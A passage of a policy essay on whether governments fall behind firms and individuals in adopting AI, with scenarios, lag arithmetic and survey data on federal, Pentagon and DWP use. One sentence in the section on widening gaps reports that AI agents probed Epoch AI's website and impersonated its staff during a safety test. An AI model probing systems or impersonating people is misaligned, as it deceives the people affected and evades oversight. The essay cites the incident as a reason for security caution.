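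Hammond compares Switzerland with Afghanistan, which both have mountains and strong local loyalties. The Swiss cantons have great autonomy inside a state that works, while Afghanistan's weak state left an opening for the Taliban to provide order.

Bullock and colleagues, including Hammond, apply the corridor to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a system that matches or beats 90 per cent of skilled adults across a wide range of mental tasks. They expect a drift towards the absent Leviathan if AGI reaches individuals and private groups faster than it reaches governments, and towards the despotic Leviathan if governments use it to watch and control people.

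Much of this depends on what the political scientist James C. Scott called *legibility*. A government can regulate only what it can see, which is why it registers births and demands financial reports. AI could let officials analyse huge streams of data as they arrive. But it could also help people hide money in complicated structures or invent identities, and billions of AI agents might do too much for anyone to follow. Bullock and colleagues call this a "legibility arms race". Digital payments have already helped shrink black markets in countries like India, while cryptocurrencies have opened new routes for laundering money.

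Bullock and colleagues also warn of *perfect enforcement*. In 2022 the US road safety regulator had Tesla recall driving software that rolled slowly through stop signs at empty junctions, as human drivers often do. Police usually let drivers off for this, but software makes every instance visible.

If a rule carries a £100 fine and officers catch one breach in 500, each breach costs the driver 20p on average. If cameras catch every breach, each one costs £100, so enforcement becomes 500 times as harsh without any change in the law. A legislature that wanted to keep the old level of deterrence would have to cut the fine to 20p.

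The corridor is more useful for naming dangers than for predicting them, because nobody has measured how wide it is or where a given country stands in it, and almost any bad outcome can be classed as either weakness or overreach. A government can also show both at once, as Australia's did with Robodebt when it cut staff checks and pursued people for money they did not owe.

### Collapse or a late rush

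Forethought thinks slow AI adoption by the US federal government could end in one of two ways. In a *state capacity collapse*, the government becomes largely ineffective, or so dependent on outsiders that they can steer it, just as it faces a pandemic or an international crisis. In a *rushed adoption*, agencies delay until a disaster or a sudden change in political priorities pushes them to install powerful AI in a hurry.

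Forethought argues that steady, early adoption is safer than either. Agencies that start early can train staff, test tools and spend the first savings on managing later systems. Those that wait will probably face fewer suppliers, who can demand better terms, and systems that are more autonomous and do more damage when they fail. If one office tries a tool before the others, it can find faults that would otherwise affect all of them at once.

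The second case works only if the other nine wait for the result. Indiana did not wait when it automated its welfare offices in stages. Forethought itself warns that steady adoption might make officials less alert to the risks, or lead them to want more automation than they can oversee.

The closest thing to a rushed adoption so far is the use of AI by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team associated with Elon Musk. It followed a change of president, not a disaster. The law professors Hartzog and Silbey report in a draft of *How AI Destroys Institutions* that DOGE used AI to monitor federal employees and combined data that agencies had deliberately kept apart to protect people's privacy and legal rights. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi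 write that DOGE also gave language models open-ended tasks, often with very bad results.

One of them asked a person close to DOGE whether firing so many experts would harm national security. The person replied that it didn't matter, because AGI would arrive in 2026 and the government would then have to cut most of those jobs anyway.

DOGE is an imperfect test, since its cuts had many motives and more time might not have made the team more careful. It also shows why adoption is a weak measure of progress. In April 2025 Forethought listed DOGE's use of AI among the signs that the government was catching up, though it described the results of such efforts as mixed.

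Forethought also wants fallbacks in case the government never catches up, such as independent auditors of AI companies, teams of experts ready to join agencies in an emergency, and private or foreign substitutes for key public functions. These could be useful in a crisis, but good private substitutes would also speed up the shift Hammond predicts, because Congress would have less reason to repair the public version.

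### Adoption as the cause of damage

Hartzog and Silbey (2025) argue in *How AI Destroys Institutions* that even careful adoption is not safe, because AI wears away institutions when it works as its designers intended. They use "institutions" to mean the shared rules and roles that make fields such as law or medicine work, not particular courts or hospitals.

Hartzog and Silbey describe three kinds of damage. First, staff who hand work to AI lose practice, and their successors have nobody to learn from. Second, software hides rules that people could otherwise question, and it will not refuse a bad order on moral grounds. They give the example of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who disobeyed orders by not reporting a missile warning that turned out to be false. Third, people who deal with machines have fewer chances to build trust with each other. In a study they cite, 42 per cent of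 workers who received careless AI-generated work from a colleague trusted that colleague less.

Much of their evidence concerns the loss of staff more than the use of AI. Canada's payroll system and Indiana's welfare offices lost expertise because managers removed the people who had it, and no language model was involved. Public trust in institutions had also fallen in polls year after year, as a Jotwell review of the article notes, so AI cannot be the only cause. The claim that AI rarely produces original ideas looks out of date, since models have solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve.

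The warning about skills is harder to dismiss. An office where AI drafts every decision may have nobody left in ten years who can tell a good draft from a bad one. Having staff regularly handle some cases without AI might prevent that, but it would use up some of the time the tool saves.

### AI as another kind of bureaucracy

Farrell and Shalizi think both the hopes and the fears exaggerate how different AI is. They build on work with Alison Gopnik and James Evans that treats large models as a *social technology*, like markets and bureaucracies. Each summarises a complicated world in a form that people can act on. A price summarises what producers know, a census category summarises a person, and a language model summarises an enormous body of text.

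Every summary leaves something out, which can favour one group over another. Nineteenth-century Chicago sorted grain into a few broad grades. The owners of grain elevators mixed just enough good grain into poor grain to reach a higher grade, and farmers struggled to explain how a technical-looking system was cheating them. People disadvantaged by an AI system may have the same difficulty.

Bullock and colleagues imagined a single AGI system that could carry out all of an agency's tasks and so overcome the limits of human officials. Farrell and Shalizi reply that officials often have to choose between goals with no common measure. In the 1930s, for example, the agency that ran American public works had to weigh immediate help for the unemployed against reviving the wider economy. Such choices are political, so more intelligence does not settle them.

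They also argue that statistical models do well on common cases at the expense of rare ones. A caseworker who meets an unusual case may rethink what the rule means, while software may apply it with unwarranted confidence. This is a fair objection to full automation, but it compares software with an attentive official, and Michigan's fraud findings were often wrong even when staff took part.

The essay does predict real gains. Language models could translate between the armed services' jargons, or combine records from field offices that have never seen each other's files. Farrell and Shalizi's "hesitant bet" is that a bureaucracy with AI will be harder to control than its critics fear or its supporters hope.

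### Slow diffusion as normal

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on his work with Sayash Kapoor, Narayanan separates the invention of AI methods from the making of products, their early use and the slower adaptation of organisations around them. O'Reilly summarises the two researchers' view as saying that adoption, not innovation, sets the pace of change. On this view, slow adoption is what history suggests we should expect, and it is useful because it gives people time to find faults and write rules before a mistake spreads everywhere.

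If this is right, firms will also change slowly, and governments will have more time to respond than Hammond thinks. The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that a technology can spread gradually and still differ in kind from earlier ones.

Slow diffusion also protects the state less than it seems to, because even light public use of chatbots can lengthen an office's queue long before the office has redesigned its work.

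### States that need fewer people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) worry in *Gradual Disempowerment* about a state that adopts AI very successfully. Governments have answered to their people partly because they needed them to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and work in government offices. Even a dictator needs police officers who will obey. If AI produced most of the income a state taxes and did most of its work, including its policing, the state might still hold elections but have less need to answer to voters.

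Their closest comparison is with *rentier states*, which are funded by oil revenue or other outside income. These governments need little tax from their citizens and can buy the loyalty of elites and the army, so they tend to be less responsive. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so outside income alone does not make a government unaccountable. It may matter whether strong institutions exist before the money arrives.

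No government is close to running without people, and the prediction that one could is about far more capable AI. But automation can already take away officials' chance to refuse, as in Robodebt, where no official reviewed each debt before the notice was sent. The Dutch childcare scandal suggests, though, that officials cannot be relied on to refuse.

This view conflicts with Forethought's advice in one respect. Kulveit and colleagues think competition between countries and the promise of cheaper, more obedient administration will push governments to replace officials. Staff who resist AI may therefore be protecting the public, even when they only want to keep their jobs. A government could address both concerns by using AI first for paperwork and last for coercion.

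### Does a faster private sector weaken the state?

Hammond's conclusion depends on the kind of work. Tax audits, lawsuits and some other public tasks are contests, where the other side's tools matter as much as the government's. Suppose an audit's chance of success equals the auditor's ability divided by the combined ability of the auditor and the tax adviser. If the two are equally able, the chance is 50 per cent. If AI then makes the auditor 20 per cent better and the adviser twice as good, the chance falls to 1.2/3.2, or 37.5 per cent. But the same 20 per cent improvement would let a pensions office decide 120 claims in the time it used to take to decide 100, however fast the private sector adopted AI.

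Companies that move quickly can also help a government, as when privately built railways let Washington extend its reach. Companies that move first are still subject to public power. New York's taxi commission licenses ride-hailing drivers, and in 2018 the city capped the number of vehicles and set a minimum for drivers' pay. Several federal agencies dropped Anthropic's models on the president's order. Governments that depend on a few suppliers can lose leverage, but they can still buy from, regulate and punish those suppliers.

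The premise that limits bind the state but not firms is weaker still. In Europe, data protection law restricts companies as well as governments. In the United States, officials can buy personal data from brokers, and the Constitution generally gives less protection to information that people have shared with a company. The Supreme Court made an exception in 2018, when it ruled that police usually need a warrant for phone location records. Monitoring by private firms could therefore make the state more intrusive, not weaker as Hammond supposes.

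### More capable or only more intrusive?

The same technology can reduce corruption with or without cutting off people who are entitled to benefits. India's fingerprint checks reduced corruption in both Andhra Pradesh and Jharkhand. People without a card could still be paid in Andhra Pradesh, but many legitimate beneficiaries in Jharkhand lost access to subsidised food.

A government that uses AI to watch people more closely may even end up understanding them less. Farrell and Shalizi cite research on authoritarian states that use AI to detect dissent. Because repression stops people from showing their opposition openly, the software has little data from which to predict unrest. Officials also distort the information they send to their superiors, and an AI system that summarised their reports would repeat the errors. In Maoist China, provincial governments exaggerated their harvests, central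 authorities took grain based on those figures, and over 30 million people starved.

Better tools therefore seem to make a state more effective at whatever its managers measure, which may not be what the public needs. A language model that reads a PIP file could look for evidence in the claimant's favour that an assessor had missed or, with almost identical software, for inconsistencies that might justify cutting the award. Whether people found the department helpful or intrusive would depend more on DWP's targets for its staff and the claimant's chance of a proper appeal than on the software.

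## Whether the gap grows or closes as AI improves

If a benefits office always adopts each new generation of AI two years after an insurance company does, whether the office is falling further behind depends on how fast AI improves and on what one compares. Forethought expects the gap between the US government and private firms to widen, partly because an agency that stays a fixed time behind faces a growing gap in capability if AI improves by more each year than the year before.

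### A fixed lag in numbers

Suppose AI capability doubles every six months. The insurer uses the newest AI, with a capability of 16, and the office uses what the insurer had two years earlier, with a capability of 1. In two years' time the insurer will have 256 and the office 16. The insurer is still 16 times as capable, but the difference has grown from 15 units to 240. In general:

ratio = 2^(lag / doubling time)

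| Progress and lag | Ratio now | Ratio in two years | Difference now | Difference in two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 6 months, 24 months behind | 16 | 16 | 15 | 240 |
| Doubles every 6 months, 12 months behind | 4 | 4 | 12 | 192 |
| Rises by 7.5 units a year, 24 months behind | 16 | 1.9 | 15 | 15 |
| Stops improving now, 24 months behind | 16 | 1 | 15 | 0 |

Halving the lag cuts the ratio from 16 to 4, but the difference still grows. The office catches up completely only if progress stops. Forethought lists such a plateau as one of three things that could keep the gap from widening, along with a government making AI adoption a top national priority or taking more direct control of AI development.

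If progress speeds up, the same lag leaves an institution further behind. The website Globaia reports that the length of the tasks AI can complete on its own doubles every four months. At that rate, the newest AI could complete tasks 64 times as long as the AI in an office two years behind could. The office would have to cut its lag to 16 months to bring that ratio back to 16.

The choice of scale also matters, because capability has no natural unit. Globaia also charts an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines more than fifty benchmarks into one score. The best score rose from 122 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 174. If the index keeps rising at a steady pace, an office that stays a fixed length of time behind will always trail by the same number of points.

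The ratio matters most in contests. In the earlier audit example, where the chance of success is the auditor's share of the two sides' combined ability, an auditor succeeds about 6 per cent of the time against an adviser 16 times as able, and 20 per cent of the time against one 4 times as able. Neither figure changes over time if the lag stays the same. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Inequality*, expect more such contests as people's AI agents begin to negotiate and compete directly with one another. An office with weaker agents could partly compensate by running more of them, but the benefit of adding more shrinks quickly if the agents are all alike.

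The absolute difference matters when people go without the output that isn't produced. If capability meant cases decided per official per day, the office would decide 15 fewer than the insurer now and 240 fewer in two years. The difference in waiting times would shrink instead. If a decision now takes the office 16 days and the insurer one day, in two years it would take the office one day and the insurer an hour and a half. The ratio would still be 16, but a claimant would probably care much less about it.

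For some tasks neither number matters much, because the software only has to be good enough. Once a model can reliably summarise a medical file, a better one adds little, so an office that lags by two years simply gets the benefit two years late.

Offices also turn only part of a model's capability into results. When AI speeds up 40 per cent of the work, as in the earlier bottleneck example, replacing a tool that does that part four times as fast with one that does it 64 times as fast raises the overall speedup only from 1.43 to 1.65. But if the insurer also redesigned its work so that the better tool handled 80 per cent of it, the insurer would work 4.7 times as fast as it did without AI, and most of its lead would come from the redesign.

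### What could widen the gap

Organisations that use AI well gain money and experience, which make the next use easier. Federal agencies keep less of both, because they may lose their savings in the next budget and contractors hold much of the expertise. Brookings found that contractors helped develop 72 per cent of the federal AI uses in full operation in 2025 for which developer details were available. The government advertised 318 technical jobs that mentioned AI skills in 2024. From the start of 2025 to April 2026, it advertised only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly required them.

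Something like compounding may already be happening inside the government. Large agencies reported an average of 211 AI uses in 2025, up from 114 the year before, while the average for small agencies rose from four to five. Differences in the agencies' missions and changes in reporting explain some of this, so the figures are only suggestive.

Firms face competitive pressure to adopt AI, but civilian agencies face very little. A new firm can replace one that falls behind and loses its customers. Allen cites research showing a jump in the creation of AI-related businesses in 2023, and notes that younger firms tend to be active users of AI. The private sector can therefore adopt AI even if many old firms never change, whereas governments rarely replace an old agency with a new one.

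So far the pressure looks weak. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives, and nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms in the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three. If they are right, agencies have some time.

Agents may widen the gap more than chatbots did. A chatbot needs only the text that someone pastes into it. An agent that collects missing records needs an account, permission to read files and perhaps change them, and someone accountable for what it does. A PIP claimant can give an agent access to her own email in a few minutes, but the official handling her claim can't decide alone to give one access to her medical file.

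Sharp and colleagues distinguish between access to a model and access to a working agent. Whoever controls a database or software platform controls what an agent can do with it, so AI could become cheap while agents' access to these systems stays restricted.

Security staff have reasons to be careful. *Our latest work*, from Epoch AI, describes three events in October 2026 in which agents probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff during an outside company's safety test. The agents reached no private data.

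Agencies also struggle to document the AI they already run. Brookings found that more than 85 per cent of the "high-impact" uses in operation in 2025 lacked some of the required information about how agencies were limiting the risks. Agencies had until April 2026 to meet minimum safeguards for these uses or stop them. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that several agencies added detail to their public lists around then, and some removed the high-impact label. Agents that act on case files would need more of this paperwork than chatbots do.

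### What could close it

*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of AI performance falls by a factor of five to ten each year. In September 2026 Epoch AI put the fall at about 13-fold a year. At these rates, a job that costs a leading firm $100 today would cost an agency between about 60 cents and $4 if it bought the same performance two years later.

Cheaper models do little for an office like DWP's, where staff already have a free assistant but lack permission to use it on case files. Cheaper models matter more for agents, which can process a lot of text on each task. Even a rich buyer can run short of computing power. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, quotes the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, who says capacity "scares" him and wants the department to match the size of the model to the job.

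Models that anyone can download also limit how far behind an agency needs to be. Epoch AI found that the best ones that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the leading models by a year or less. An agency that ran one on its own machines could keep sensitive files in-house, and no supplier could withdraw the model in a dispute. But the agency would need engineers to run it, who are scarce.

Agents may also make old software less of an obstacle. An agent that reads a screen and uses a mouse and keyboard can work in a forty-year-old system much as a clerk does, without anyone building a connection to it. It could copy a claimant's details between two databases that have never exchanged records. If this worked reliably, agencies could use AI in their systems before they finished modernising them.

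There is little published evidence on how well agents do this in government offices. The agent would still need a login, and if it misread a field, it could put the same mistake into thousands of records. If the stopgap worked, the agency might also have one more reason to put off replacing the old system. Results from other office work are a reason for caution. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own staff's tasks, and none met its standard for an employee.

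Karpathy expected the individual's advantage to shrink once money could buy much better AI. In 2025, he wrote, Bill Gates talked to the same GPT-4o as everyone else. But developers can spend more on training, let a model work on a problem for longer, or run many copies and combine their answers. All three let large organisations buy better results. Distillation, which trains small models to imitate large ones, helps preserve the individual's advantage by making good AI cheap.

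Which of these matters more depends on how many tasks someone has. If a strong agent costs £5 per case, a claimant with one appeal worth £1,000 would gladly pay that. An office with 100 cases a week would pay £26,000 a year, nearly the £30,000 salary of the caseworker in the Baumol example. An insurer could fund this out of what it saved, but a benefits office would need the money in its budget first. The change Karpathy predicted could therefore narrow the gap between individuals and institutions while widening the one between firms and agencies. A fivefold fall in price would cut the office's bill to £5,200, which would be much easier to fund.

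### Trends since 2023

Some of the figures in the table come from Gallup polls that Semafor reported in two articles, including *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026). The earlier Census Bureau figures for firms come from Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026).

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| British public sector workers who have used generative AI at work | 22% (2023) | 55% (March 2025) | Esnaashari and colleagues |
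| American public sector employees who use AI at work | 28% (spring 2024) | 43% (late 2025) | Semafor |
| American employees who say their organisation has adopted AI | 41% (early 2026) | 47% (spring 2026) | Semafor |
| AI uses reported by US civilian agencies | about 2,100 (2024) | about 3,600 (2025) | Brookings |
| US defence personnel who have used generative AI | about 80,000 (early 2025) | 1.7 million (September 2026) | Harper |
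| American firms that use AI to produce goods or services | 3.7% (September 2023) | about 10% (late 2025) | Tabarrok |
| American firms that use AI in any business function | 17.3% (November 2025) | 24.6% (autumn 2026) | Kent Applied |

The British figure, which covers only individuals, rose by 33 points in about 16 months. Both surveys used an unweighted online sample. Without a matching 2023 figure for employers, the rise doesn't show whether the gap grew.

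Gallup's polls are better for that because the same survey covers workers' own use and their employers' adoption. McGraw (2026) reported for the public sector HR association PSHRA that in early 2026 half of American employees used AI at work and 41 per cent said their organisation had adopted it. By the second quarter the figures were 52 and 47 per cent, so the gap had shrunk from about nine points to five in three months. Two polls are weak evidence of a trend, but the February survey had 23,717 respondents, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the change. The polls cover all employees, and the gap may be closing more slowly in government.

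Counts of federal AI uses are harder to interpret. Brookings reports growth of 69 per cent between 2024 and 2025. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) gives 105 per cent because it uses a lower 2024 count, probably from an early version. NASA's count rose from 18 to 425 after it began to include research projects, and the agency told FedScoop that its actual use had not changed much. Without NASA, Brookings' figure falls to about 50 per cent. Nearly 60 per cent of the uses whose stage is known were still pilots or had not started.

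At 11 agencies, generative AI uses rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024, while all AI uses roughly doubled, according to GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025).

The military has moved faster. The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, its own portal to commercial AI models, in December 2025. By late September 2026, 1.7 million of its 3 million personnel had used it, or 57 per cent, and about 17 per cent used it nearly every day. Among all American employees in the spring, 52 per cent used AI at work and 15 per cent used it daily. The department had caught up with the national workforce in under ten months. (Officials disagree on the exact number. Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reports a figure higher than the total another official gave that same week.)

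The department has money, a central order to adopt, and rivals abroad that put pressure on it somewhat as competitors do on a firm. Civilian agencies have also handed out AI tools widely. A White House budget official told a conference in April 2026 that more than three quarters of the largest agencies had each given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees.

Firms' use of AI rose by about six percentage points in two years in the Census Bureau's older series, and by seven points in 11 months in the newer one. The newer question is broader, so its wording could explain part of the faster growth. Short runs of data can also mislead. In September 2025 a widely shared chart seemed to show large firms giving up on AI, because their reported use had slipped from about 14 to 12 per cent. Under the new question, Willison found that use at firms with at least 250 employees rose from about 30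 per cent in February 2026 to about 40 per cent in October.

The share of businesses that pay for AI has also grown faster among large and medium-sized firms than among small ones, according to Ramp's figures on the FRED Blog. That fits Karpathy's expectation about budgets, but it could equally mean that a bigger firm is more likely to have at least one team that pays for AI.

### Organisations that adopted fast

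AI companies show that an organisation can change how it works within a couple of years. Anthropic stated in an October 2026 securities filing, reported by Infobae, that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September. Its engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of typing each line, which is a redesign of the process as well as a change of tools.

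Few other organisations could copy Anthropic quickly. It makes the model it uses, so it has the newest version first and its staff know where the model fails. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's business also depends on showing customers that the product works.

Code also suits AI unusually well. Programmers can run a test to see whether a change works, and can undo it if it doesn't. No test can prove that a PIP award is right, and correcting a wrong decision doesn't undo the two months a claimant has gone without money. A benefits office might still copy part of the method, for example by having a model check thousands of past decisions against what tribunals later ruled.

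### Access may catch up before redesign

Institutions seem likely to close the gap in access first. Chatbots have become cheap to buy, and the share of Pentagon staff using generative AI rose from about 3 per cent to more than half in less than two years. An agency that buys AI as a continuing service can also get new models within months of everyone else.

The gap in process redesign will probably take longer to close, and between firms and agencies it may widen before it narrows. Even among firms, most of the change is shallow. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 57 per cent of the American firms that used AI used it in three or fewer business functions, and 66 per cent used it only to help people with tasks. The Census Bureau has asked businesses twice, two years apart, how AI affected their total employment, and about 95 per cent reported no change each time. Employment is a rough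 measure of redesign, since a firm can redesign its work without hiring or firing anyone, but widespread redesign would probably have changed it at more firms.

The Pentagon gave its staff access to AI first, and they had built 100,000 agents by April 2026. In September, Stanley said the department was still working out how to fit agents into its workflows. Collins (2026) reports in *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* that a task force has begun to streamline the work of some units, including the 82nd Airborne Division.

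Counts of licences and use cases can't separate the two gaps. These observations could:

| Observation | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| In repeated surveys, employers' adoption rises faster than workers' own use | The access gap is closing |
| Fewer staff use unapproved tools, and officials may use approved ones on case files | The access gap is closing |
| Agencies take longer to clear each new type of AI, such as agents, for use with personal data | The access gap is growing |
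| AI uses move from pilots into full operation, and agencies drop the steps they replace | The redesign gap is closing |
| Waiting times and costs per case fall, with no rise in errors | The redesign gap is closing |
| Private insurers settle disability claims much faster each year, and benefits offices do not | The redesign gap is growing |

The cost figures can mislead at first, because an agency can look less productive while it retrains staff and cleans up records. Error figures can mislead too, since a fall in successful appeals could mean better decisions or fewer people with the energy to appeal.

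DWP could track both gaps. The share of officials allowed to put a claimant's letter into an approved AI tool would measure access. The typical wait for a reconsideration and the share of DWP decisions that tribunals overturn would better indicate redesign. If every official had access but the wait stayed the same, the department would have caught up with its claimants in little more than having the tool.
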